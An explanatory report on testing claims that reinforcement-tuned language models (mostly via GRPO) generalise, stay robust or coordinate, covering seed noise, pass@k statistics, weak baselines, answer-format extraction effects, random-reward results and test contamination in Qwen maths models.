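# Testing claims of robustness, generalisation and coordination in reinforcement-tuned models

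## What a claim of robustness, generalisation or coordination says

Reinforcement tuning is further training in which a pretrained language or vision-language model writes answers, a reward scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method's best-known algorithm "a standard tool" for improving reasoning. Besides reporting a higher score on the task they trained for, researchers often claim that the tuned model is robust, generalises beyond its training data, or coordinates well with other agents. These claims need different evidence, and the same numbers can support one while contradicting another.

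### From a pretrained model to a tuned one

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Pretraining sets those probabilities by making the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it further, usually in two stages.

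The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers supply a question and an example answer, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the question and the earlier tokens. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the objective as a sum of −log P(token | question, earlier tokens), which training minimises. A token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.7, so training pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write.

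Reinforcement tuning needs no example answers, because the model writes its own and receives a score for each. In preference tuning, the score comes from a second model trained to imitate human judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a Chinese reasoning model, used such a program to compare the final answers to maths problems with the known solutions and to run test cases on the model's code. It also gave a format reward of equal weight for placing the reasoning between certain tags.

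*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT and reinforcement tuning with one formula, in which each update takes the direction that would make a token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement tuning, the model generates the text, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative, so the model also learns from its failures. This difference makes the two methods harder to compare fairly. As Hou and colleagues point out, a reinforcement run that samples eight answers per question trains on eight times as many answers as an SFT run with one per question.

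The order of the stages varies too. The DeepSeek team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement alone, then built DeepSeek-R1 by alternating SFT and reinforcement. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, ran SFT first because it stabilised the format of the model's output. "The model before tuning" can therefore mean the raw pretrained model or one that has already been through SFT, and the gain may be much larger when measured against the raw model.

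### One GRPO step with four answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, scores each answer against other answers to the same question. For example, a model asked "What is 17 × 24?" might write four answers ending in 408, 398, 418 and 408. The answers differ because sampling is random. The software records the probability of each token as the model writes it. A checking program then compares each final number with the correct answer, 408, and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1.

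The next step turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than its group. The group mean is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, so the standard deviation is √0.25 = 0.5, and dividing by it gives the advantages:

+1, −1, −1, +1

This calculation uses the group size, four, as the denominator in the standard deviation, as *MedLoc-R1* (2026) does in applying GRPO to medical images. Software that divides by three instead gets a standard deviation of about 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87. The direction of the update stays the same.

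Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of all the tokens in the two answers ending in 408 and lowers it for all the tokens in the other two, including any sound intermediate steps in them. To limit these changes, a clip divides each token's new probability by the recorded one and ignores any push beyond a narrow band around 1, typically about 20% either way according to Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training. A token from a correct answer that started at 0.10 gets no further push from this batch once it reaches 0.12. Many versions also penalise drift from a reference copy of the model, although Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, gives that penalty a default weight of zero.

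Training then updates the weights, and the updated model answers the next batch of questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step.

If all four answers had been wrong, every reward would equal the group mean of 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the question would contribute nothing to the update. Four correct answers have the same effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives the same rule for groups of eight. Verma once saw a reward stay at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and no answer succeeded. GRPO strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so for any gain it is reasonable to ask whether the untuned model could already find the right answers, only less often.

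The name GRPO also covers several slightly different formulas, so two papers that both report using it may have trained with different incentives. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the deviations when two of four answers are right, but multiplies them by 2.31 when only one is. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias by question difficulty and proposes a variant without the division. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that hard questions with one lucky success then count for less, though they may be the most instructive. The original formula also divides by the length of each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets.

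### The vocabulary of a comparison

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the training data in some way that researchers should specify, because the term covers both small and large differences. Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tested them out of distribution with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Hou and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on science, planning and language tasks.

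A claim of generalisation also depends on which stage of training the data are new to. *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, in its reinforcement stage, and counted all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain. The preceding SFT stage had used a wider set of questions, so a benchmark could be new to the reinforcement stage but not to the model.

Held-out data are not used in training or in any development decision, such as when to stop training or which prompt to use. Being held-out is separate from being out-of-distribution. A random tenth of the training questions, set aside until the end, is held-out but in-distribution. If a team uses out-of-distribution data, such as scans from an unfamiliar hospital, to pick its best checkpoint (a saved state of the model), those data are no longer held-out.

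The comparator is the model or method against which researchers measure a gain, such as the untuned model, the same model after SFT, or a rival system. An ablation is a rerun with one component removed or replaced, such as the same training without the format reward, to find out how much of the gain depends on that component. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a run. Training seeds determine things like the order of the questions and the answers sampled during training, while evaluation seeds determine the answers sampled in the test. Repeating a test five times on one trained model shows how much the score varies between tests, but not how different the model would have been if the team had trained it again.

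### One sample or many

A model's answers vary from sample to sample, so scoring requires a rule for how many tries it gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, so pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

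To estimate pass@k without a lot of noise, Chen and colleagues draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample draws that contain only wrong answers. For the four answers above, n = 4 and c = 2, so pass@1 is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For pass@2 there are six possible pairs, only one of which consists of the two wrong answers, and the estimate is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

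Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, is biased. That formula gives 0.75 here. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is one half, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75. Averaged over all possible sets of four samples, the proper estimator gives exactly 0.75, while the formula gives 0.69. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the proper estimator requires that the samples be independent draws from the model and that their number, n, be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for k up to 100; four would be far too few in practice.

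Tuning can move the two measures in opposite directions. On a test of two problems, a model might solve the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1 before tuning, and afterwards solve the first with probability 0.9 and the second never. Pass@1 would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, while pass@10 would fall from about 0.83 to 0.50. The tuned model would be more reliable on a single attempt but able to solve fewer of the problems. The results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so comparing two models at a single temperature can favour one of them.

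### Three different claims

From here on, a claim of generalisation means that the tuned model scores higher than the comparator on shifted data. A claim of robustness means that its score falls less than the comparator's when the data shift. With the following invented scores, in per cent, one claim is true and the other is false.

| | Comparator | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution score | 60 | 70 | +10 |
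| Score under shift | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Drop | 20 | 26 | +6 |

The tuned model generalises better than the comparator, scoring 44 under the shift against 40, but it is less robust, losing 26 points where the comparator loses 20. The drop widens whenever a model gains more in distribution than under shift, which often happens when it is tuned on in-distribution data. The tuned model is still the better choice for the shifted setting. However, a reader who takes "robust" to mean that the in-distribution score will carry over will overestimate the tuned model's score by more than the comparator's.

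A drop can't be interpreted without the two scores behind it, because a worse model can also have a smaller drop. For example, a model that scores 50 in distribution and 38 under shift drops only 12 points but is worse than the comparator on both tests. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023), a paper on image classifiers, makes the general point that closing the gap can mean lower accuracy.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a more careful measure called effective robustness. Models with higher in-distribution scores tend to have higher shifted scores too, so the measure compares a model's shifted score with the score that this trend predicts. Suppose that, across many ordinary models on the two tests in the table, each extra in-distribution point goes with 0.6 extra points under shift. Starting from the comparator's scores, the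 predicted shifted score for a model with an in-distribution score of 70 is 46, and the tuned model falls 2 points short. If the trend were 0.3 points, the prediction would be 43 and the tuned model would beat it by 1. The conclusion therefore depends on having enough other models to estimate the trend. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that models with different training data do not share one natural in-distribution test, and proposes using several.

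The 2020 paper pairs effective robustness with "relative robustness", the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, and argues that a useful intervention should improve both. This report calls relative robustness "generalisation". Because these terms are not standardised, a reader has to check what was subtracted from what to get the number.

To claim coordination is to claim that several agents achieve more together than their separate abilities explain, so testing the claim requires an estimate of what they would achieve without coordinating. If two agents each solve half of a set of tasks, their failures are independent, and a perfect checker keeps whichever answer is right, the pair will solve 75% of the tasks, which is the same calculation as pass@2. If a job has two halves and each agent completes its own half 90% of the time, independent work yields 81%. Only a result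 above such a baseline needs coordination to explain it. Even then, agents that trained together may have settled on conventions that fail with other partners, so researchers also test them in cross-play, with partners from other training runs.

### What else could have produced the gain

Claims of robustness, generalisation and coordination are all causal. Suppose we observe that a tuned model scores 44 and its comparator scores 40. Claiming that tuning made the model generalise better means that tuning produced the 4-point difference, and that the same model, with the same resources and on the same test, would not have gained those points without it. There are five other possible explanations for the difference.

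The difference may be noise, no larger than another seed or another small batch of questions would produce on its own (on a 50-question test, 4 points is two questions). The comparator may be weak because it had a clumsy prompt, poor sampling settings or less training data than the tuned model. The pretraining data may be contaminated with test questions or answers, so that tuning only makes them easier to recall. The shifted test may share a format or a grader with the training, so the model may have learned to put its answer where the checking program reads it. The tuned system may also use more compute, through longer answers, more samples or more agents, and the comparator might have done as well with the same amount.

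## Maths-reasoning models re-tested with more seeds and correct baselines

In early 2025, many groups applied reinforcement tuning to small open models and reported large gains in competition mathematics. Two re-examinations published that year traced much of the reported progress to noise and weak baselines. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the findings apply most directly to small models of that period.

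In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models released by other groups. Two of their tests were very short. AIME'24 has 30 questions from a 2024 American invitational maths exam, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and AMC'23 has 40 questions from an easier contest.

### Twenty runs of the same test

The group first gave nine models the same tests 20 times, changing only the evaluation seed. Each model's score had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across those runs. Moving a model to a different computing cluster, with the seeds and settings unchanged, shifted its score by up to 8 points. The choice of evaluation software mattered less, though one 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% on AIME'24 with one package and 17.7% with another. Scores also fell when a limit on output length cut off long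 solutions before the answer.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated the released models under one protocol. They used identical rented machines, chose the best sampling settings for each model, and averaged ten seeds on the AIME and AMC tests. Several of the models shared a starting point, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. These are some of the mean scores, in per cent:

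| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on the AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench tests. In the re-evaluation, their three models beat the starting model by 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points on AIME'24. On OlympiadBench, the first two scored 0.8 and 1.3 points higher than the starting model, and the third scored 0.6 lower. None of these differences was statistically significant.

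AIME'25, the following year's exam, provided 30 new questions. Every model in the table scored lower on it, including the starting model, which dropped 6.4 points, so the change in each model's gain over its starting model is more informative than the drop in its score. STILL-3's gain shrank from 6.0 points to 1.7. The gains shrank more for models tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model from Alibaba. LIMR scored 10.0 points above its starting model on AIME'24 but 0.9 below it on AIME'25, while Oat-Zero's gain fell from 7.3 points to 0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older exam. Developers can overfit to an exam without training on its questions if they choose their data, settings or checkpoint by watching the score on it, though contamination would produce the same pattern of scores.

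DeepScaleR was the exception among the models tuned from the small DeepSeek model. It gained 8.3 points on AIME'24 and 8.0 on AIME'25, and Hochlehnert and colleagues judged its improvement significant across the six benchmarks, although it gained only half a point on Minerva. When they allowed ten attempts per question on AIME'24, its lead over the starting model fell to 0.2 points. On that exam, tuning seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve.

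Gains were more reliable when tuning started from a raw pretrained model. Open-Reasoner-Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME'24 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME'25. It also beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on five of the six tests.

### Why thirty questions are so few

A model that is right 30% of the time scores 1 or 0 on each question, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Its mean score over 30 questions has a variance of 0.21/30 = 0.007 and a standard error of √0.007 = 0.084, or 8.4 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 30% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 14% and 46%. If two models at this level are tested on separate sets of 30 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, 11.8 points, and a gain must reach about 23 points to be statistically significant at the conventional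 5% level.

This uncertainty has two parts, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another 30 questions of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. Prediction noise comes from sampling the answers. If pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly and p is the average of these chances, then

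p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the question part and the second is the sampling part. With N questions and K evaluation seeds, the squared standard error is

question part / N + sampling part / (N × K)

K appears only under the sampling part, so extra seeds cannot shrink the question part.

Suppose a model solves 6 of the 30 questions with probability 0.9 and the other 24 with probability 0.15, so its average accuracy is 0.30. The variance between questions is 0.09 and the variance from sampling is 0.12, which add up to the 0.21 above. The standard error is 8.4 points with one seed, 5.8 with ten and 5.5 with a hundred. Even a million seeds would leave it at 5.5, because reducing it further requires more questions.

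The same arithmetic applies to the starting model in the table, which had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across its ten runs of AIME'24. At 28.7% accuracy, the total standard error for one run is 8.26 points, so the choice of questions must account for about √(8.26² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points. If a model's answers to 30 questions are independent draws, the standard deviation across seeds cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, at any accuracy. The standard deviations near 15 points in the variance study must therefore have had another cause, which shifted many answers together within a run.

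Lowering the temperature does not solve this problem. Wang found that on one coding test, the variance from sampling was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and the variance from the questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of such tests, advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

### Comparing models question by question

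Most studies need the difference between two models more than they need either model's exact accuracy, and that difference is easier to measure. If both models answer the same questions, a hard set pulls both scores down together, and much of the question part cancels. For models A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose tuning adds 0.1 to the example model's chance of answering each question correctly, raising its accuracy from 30% to 40%, and each model gets ten seeds. Treating the two scores as if they came from different exams gives the 10-point gain a standard error of 8.3 points, which is too large to establish an improvement. Subtracting the scores question by question removes the question part of the error, because the improvement is the same on every question. Only the sampling part remains, and the standard error falls to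 3.0 points, which is small enough to establish a clear gain from the same data. Real improvements vary across questions, so in practice some of the question part remains.

Wang calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect is 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, he found that sampling answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did, so extra evaluation seeds are well worth using once the comparison is paired.

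For the scores in the table, which use ten seeds each, the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.1 points for Open-RS3's 1.0-point gain on AIME'24 and 2.6 points for DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain.

### Training again instead of testing again

A claim that a training method is better is about the models it tends to produce, but repeating an evaluation with different seeds measures only one of those models. An evaluation seed affects each question independently, so its effects average out over many questions. Wang points out that a training seed can shift the answers to many questions at once, so neither adding questions nor sampling more answers removes its effect. When he compared models that differed only in their training seed, one test found significant differences more often than chance would produce, and another found them less often.

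Several teams published repeated training runs in 2026, and the results vary a lot. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, using three training seeds for each. On AIME pass@1, Cue-GRPO led by 1.0 point in the run chosen as the main experiment but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two seeds. On pass@256, it led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The repeated runs therefore support the claim that Cue-GRPO helps when a model gets many attempts at a problem, but not that it helps with a single attempt.

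A training run can also occasionally turn out badly by chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, three fine-tuning runs of the same configuration gave two models that scored near 76 and one that scored 68.7. That gap was larger than the effect of any change the team tried to the data or recipe. Noise can also differ between skills. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 18 points in calling software tools, which a second training seed reproduced. In maths, however, a statistically insignificant loss of 1.5 points with one seed became a significant loss of 4.0 with the other.

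Small gains can still be real. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new method, VEPO, with GRPO, using the same three training seeds for both. On 7-billion-parameter models, VEPO's average score across six maths benchmarks was higher by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points on the three seeds. The mean gain is 2.2 points, with a standard error of 0.15. With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 0.7 points either side of the mean, but it is still well above zero. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) also reports gains on four maths benchmarks that were larger than the standard deviation across three training runs.

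Training noise may be smaller in bigger models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which covers reinforcement tuning on programming problems, reports a standard deviation across three training seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most about 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter ones. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out software tasks, found differences of 1.6 to 2.0 points between three nearly identical runs and attributed most of the variation on individual tests to evaluation noise.

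### Starting scores that were too low

Running more seeds does not correct an understated baseline, which adds the same false gain to every run. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement tuning for this problem. They compared the score each paper reported for the untuned model with the model's official score or the score measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers understated the untuned model's score, and in several cases the tuned model scored lower than the untuned model did under a proper evaluation.

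Two of the papers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, and reported lower scores for the untuned model than three other papers did. *Spurious Rewards* reported 49.4%, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), which tuned models on a single maths problem, reported 51.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% in their re-evaluation, and two other reinforcement-tuning papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the one-example paper reported 36.0% before tuning, compared with 51.7% in the re-evaluation. After tuning, it reported 79.2% for the 7B model and 73.6% for the 1.5B model. Measured from the re-evaluation's starting scores, the gains fall from 28.2 to 14.9 percentage points for the 7B model and from 37.6 to 21.9 for the 1.5B model.

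The low scores may have causes unrelated to the model's mathematical ability, such as an unsuitable prompt, poor sampling settings, a tight limit on output length or a grading program that missed correct answers. Chandak and colleagues concede that some official scores came from prompts containing worked examples, which makes the comparison with an example-free test slightly unfair. They argue that a method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

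Subtracting the missing points is only a rough correction, however, because it assumes that the tuned models were already getting their full score. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper of that name, subtracts about 15 points from each gain the paper reports. The gain from rewarding correct answers drops from 28.8 points to about 15, and the gain from merely rewarding answers in the expected format drops from 16.4 to nearly nothing. A reader of the essay objected that a better evaluation might have added 15 points to the tuned models as well, leaving the gains intact. The essayists agreed that it would be best to test both versions the same way, but as far as they knew, the papers' tuned models had not been released.

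Hochlehnert and colleagues used one protocol to test three other models tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both before and after tuning, and found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. This suggests that the larger published gains were roughly twice the real improvement.

*Spurious Rewards* expanded its experiments in June 2025 and reported that its results held across several prompts. But *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, also reports that changing the prompt can raise the untuned model's score. Using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt, and adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised it by 15.0. For this model, the choice of prompt can therefore matter more than tuning.

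In a similar comparison, the one-example paper put its single training problem, with a solution the model had written itself, into the prompt of the untuned 7-billion-parameter model. The score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, only 3.8 points below the score after tuning on that problem. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prompt fell much further short of tuning, reaching 59.0% against 72.8%.

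### How a new answer format passes for better reasoning

Many maths tests use a program called an extractor to find a model's final answer before checking it. The extractor looks for the answer inside the typesetting command \boxed{}. Reinforcement tuning rewards a model only when the checker can find its answer, so the model quickly learns to use \boxed{}. An untuned model may state the right answer in an ordinary sentence and get no credit.

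The one-example paper measured how much learning the answer format could contribute by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 1,200 problems with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 65.0%. Rewarding only correct answers to the same problems raised it from 36.0% to 73.6%, so learning the format was enough for 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained. The share of outputs containing a boxed answer rose from 60% to 94% with the format reward and to 100% with the correctness reward.

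The researchers asked another language model to read each response and look for the correct answer anywhere in it. This put the untuned model at 35.8%, almost the same as before, so the extractor had not simply been overlooking correct answers. Around 40% of the untuned model's responses had trailed off into repetition, which the researchers suggest may have kept it from reaching a final answer. Training for the format apparently taught the model to finish its responses, which is useful but doesn't require better mathematics.

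Outside mathematics, most of a measured gain can come from how answers are extracted. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each an untuned model and its successor tuned on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Lyu scored each set of answers twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a more flexible extractor that accepted a clearly stated answer with or without a box. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the flexible one, so 82% of the apparent gain was a change of format. When language models read the responses in place of the flexible extractor, the figure was 77%.

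Four extractors scored the same answers from one of these pairs to 500 science questions. The two that read only the box gave a gain of 30.6 points. One that also picked letters out of the text gave a gain of 1.0, and one that looked for a line beginning "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8.

Lyu's percentage can't be used to correct published results, because the developers of these models used their own prompts and a script that also extracts letters from the text. On free-form maths problems, where both versions of a model boxed nearly all their answers, the format gain was close to zero. It is larger on some other maths tests. Lyu cites work by Chang and colleagues (2026) in which most of the in-domain gain measured by a strict scorer came from answers becoming easier for the scorer to parse.

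### Larger models and later tests

Lyu got a very different result for Qwen2.5-32B tuned with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Format accounted for 2.1% of the gain outside mathematics, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. He had declared in advance that a share below 40% would limit his main finding to models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The larger untuned model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, so tuning could do little to improve its formatting. With only one such pair of models, it is unclear whether size, the training recipe or the original model caused the difference.

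Later work has also used a stronger untuned baseline. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares tuned models with power sampling, a method that makes an untuned model favour its own more probable solutions. It also tests a hybrid that samples from the untuned model but substitutes the tuned model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differ. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain from tuning with substitutions at only about 4% of positions, and on MATH-500 it did substantially better than power sampling for three pairs of models. Better sampling alone therefore could not supply the full gain from tuning, even though that gain depended on few tokens.

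According to Lyu, Wang and Heckel (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt every model, including the untuned ones, to the benchmark's format and style. After that, the performance gap between the fine-tuned models and their starting models largely disappeared. The models tested included SimpleRL-Zoo, one of the families in which Lyu found a large format effect.

Supervised training can produce gains much larger than any of the noise described here. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 20,000 worked maths solutions raised its AIME'24 score from 14.7% to 55.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across three training seeds. The evidence for reinforcement tuning at larger scale is more piecemeal. The DAPO model passed the answer-format test, and the 32-billion-parameter programming models gave stable scores when retrained, but neither study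 ran both tests on the same model.

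## Models that improved when rewarded at random

Repeated runs and a fair baseline show how much a tuned model has improved, but not whether the reward caused the improvement. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and giving each answer a random reward of 1 or 0, with equal probability, regardless of whether it was correct. After 300 training steps, the model's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

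### The random reward as a placebo

The two runs used the same questions, the same number of answers per question and the same optimiser, so the random reward works like the placebo in a drug trial. If part of a gain also appears with the random reward, researchers cannot attribute that part to the reward's information about which answers are right. Here, that information added 7.7 points. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Shao and colleagues recommend such rewards as "diagnostic controls".

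The comparison is also still valid if the paper understated the untuned model's score, as Chandak and colleagues argued. Both runs started from the same model, so a higher starting score would reduce both gains equally and leave the difference between them at 7.7 points.

The team tried other faulty rewards as well. The June 2025 version of the paper gives these gains on MATH-500:

| What the reward paid for | Gain in points |
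|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untuned model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The untuned model's most common answer, only where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model at random 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time also produced large gains, while never rewarding it changed nothing.

In two other model families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, random rewards usually led to little gain or a loss. Many groups had drawn their conclusions about reinforcement tuning mainly from Qwen models, so much of their methods' success may have been due to the model.

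When a coin toss decides the reward, a rewarded answer gets a positive advantage and an unrewarded one gets a negative advantage, so every answer's advantage averages zero over many tosses. Individual updates still change the weights, because 16 tosses almost never all come out the same, but these changes should make the model drift at random. Any explanation of the result must account for why this drift improved the score.

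### Code that nothing runs

Shao and colleagues found that, before tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

If the accuracy of code and prose answers had stayed the same, the shift towards code would have added (0.956 − 0.650) × (60.9 − 28.0) = 10.1 points, about half of the gain. In the team's own breakdown, a similar share of the improvement (58.3%, averaged over the different rewards) came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

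The researchers then changed the habit directly by rewarding the model for any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps it was writing code in more than 99% of its answers and scoring higher. Rewarding boxed answers no longer improved scores once the researchers withheld the reward from answers with Python. However, rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so code cannot be the only useful habit that training strengthened.

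Whether a habit helps also depends on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers. It was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it, and it improved by abandoning code.

Correct rewards had a different effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which used code more at first, then less as its prose answers became more accurate. Two runs can therefore end with similar scores after learning different things. The 7.7-point difference measures only the effect of correct rewards on the score.

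### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model was recalling the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

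In one example, the prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The rest of the question can't be deduced from those words, but Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

Given the first 60% of each problem, neither Qwen nor Llama completed the text of any LiveMathBench problem released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models. Llama also completed none of the problems in AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model, when given 60% of the text, but it completed 10% of them when given 80%, presumably because some short endings are easy to guess.

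These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. It is a further claim that recall produced the gain from random rewards. To test it, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no model could have memorised. Many answers have long decimals, so they gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct value was b:

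reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(The original adds a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct value is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 8,686 earns about 0.49.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

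This fits the contamination explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in type as well as age. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for long decimal arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the untuned model's MATH-500 score, and that much of the apparent gain from tuning only restored the score the model had reached without the template.

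Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall in a model's internal activity. They took 128 MATH-500 questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered wrongly before tuning with a spurious reward and correctly afterwards. They built a detector for internal activity typical of such questions, and weakened 50 neurons in one layer whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 questions, and 19 of the answers became wrong. It did not fire on any of the 30 questions from AIME 2025 or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

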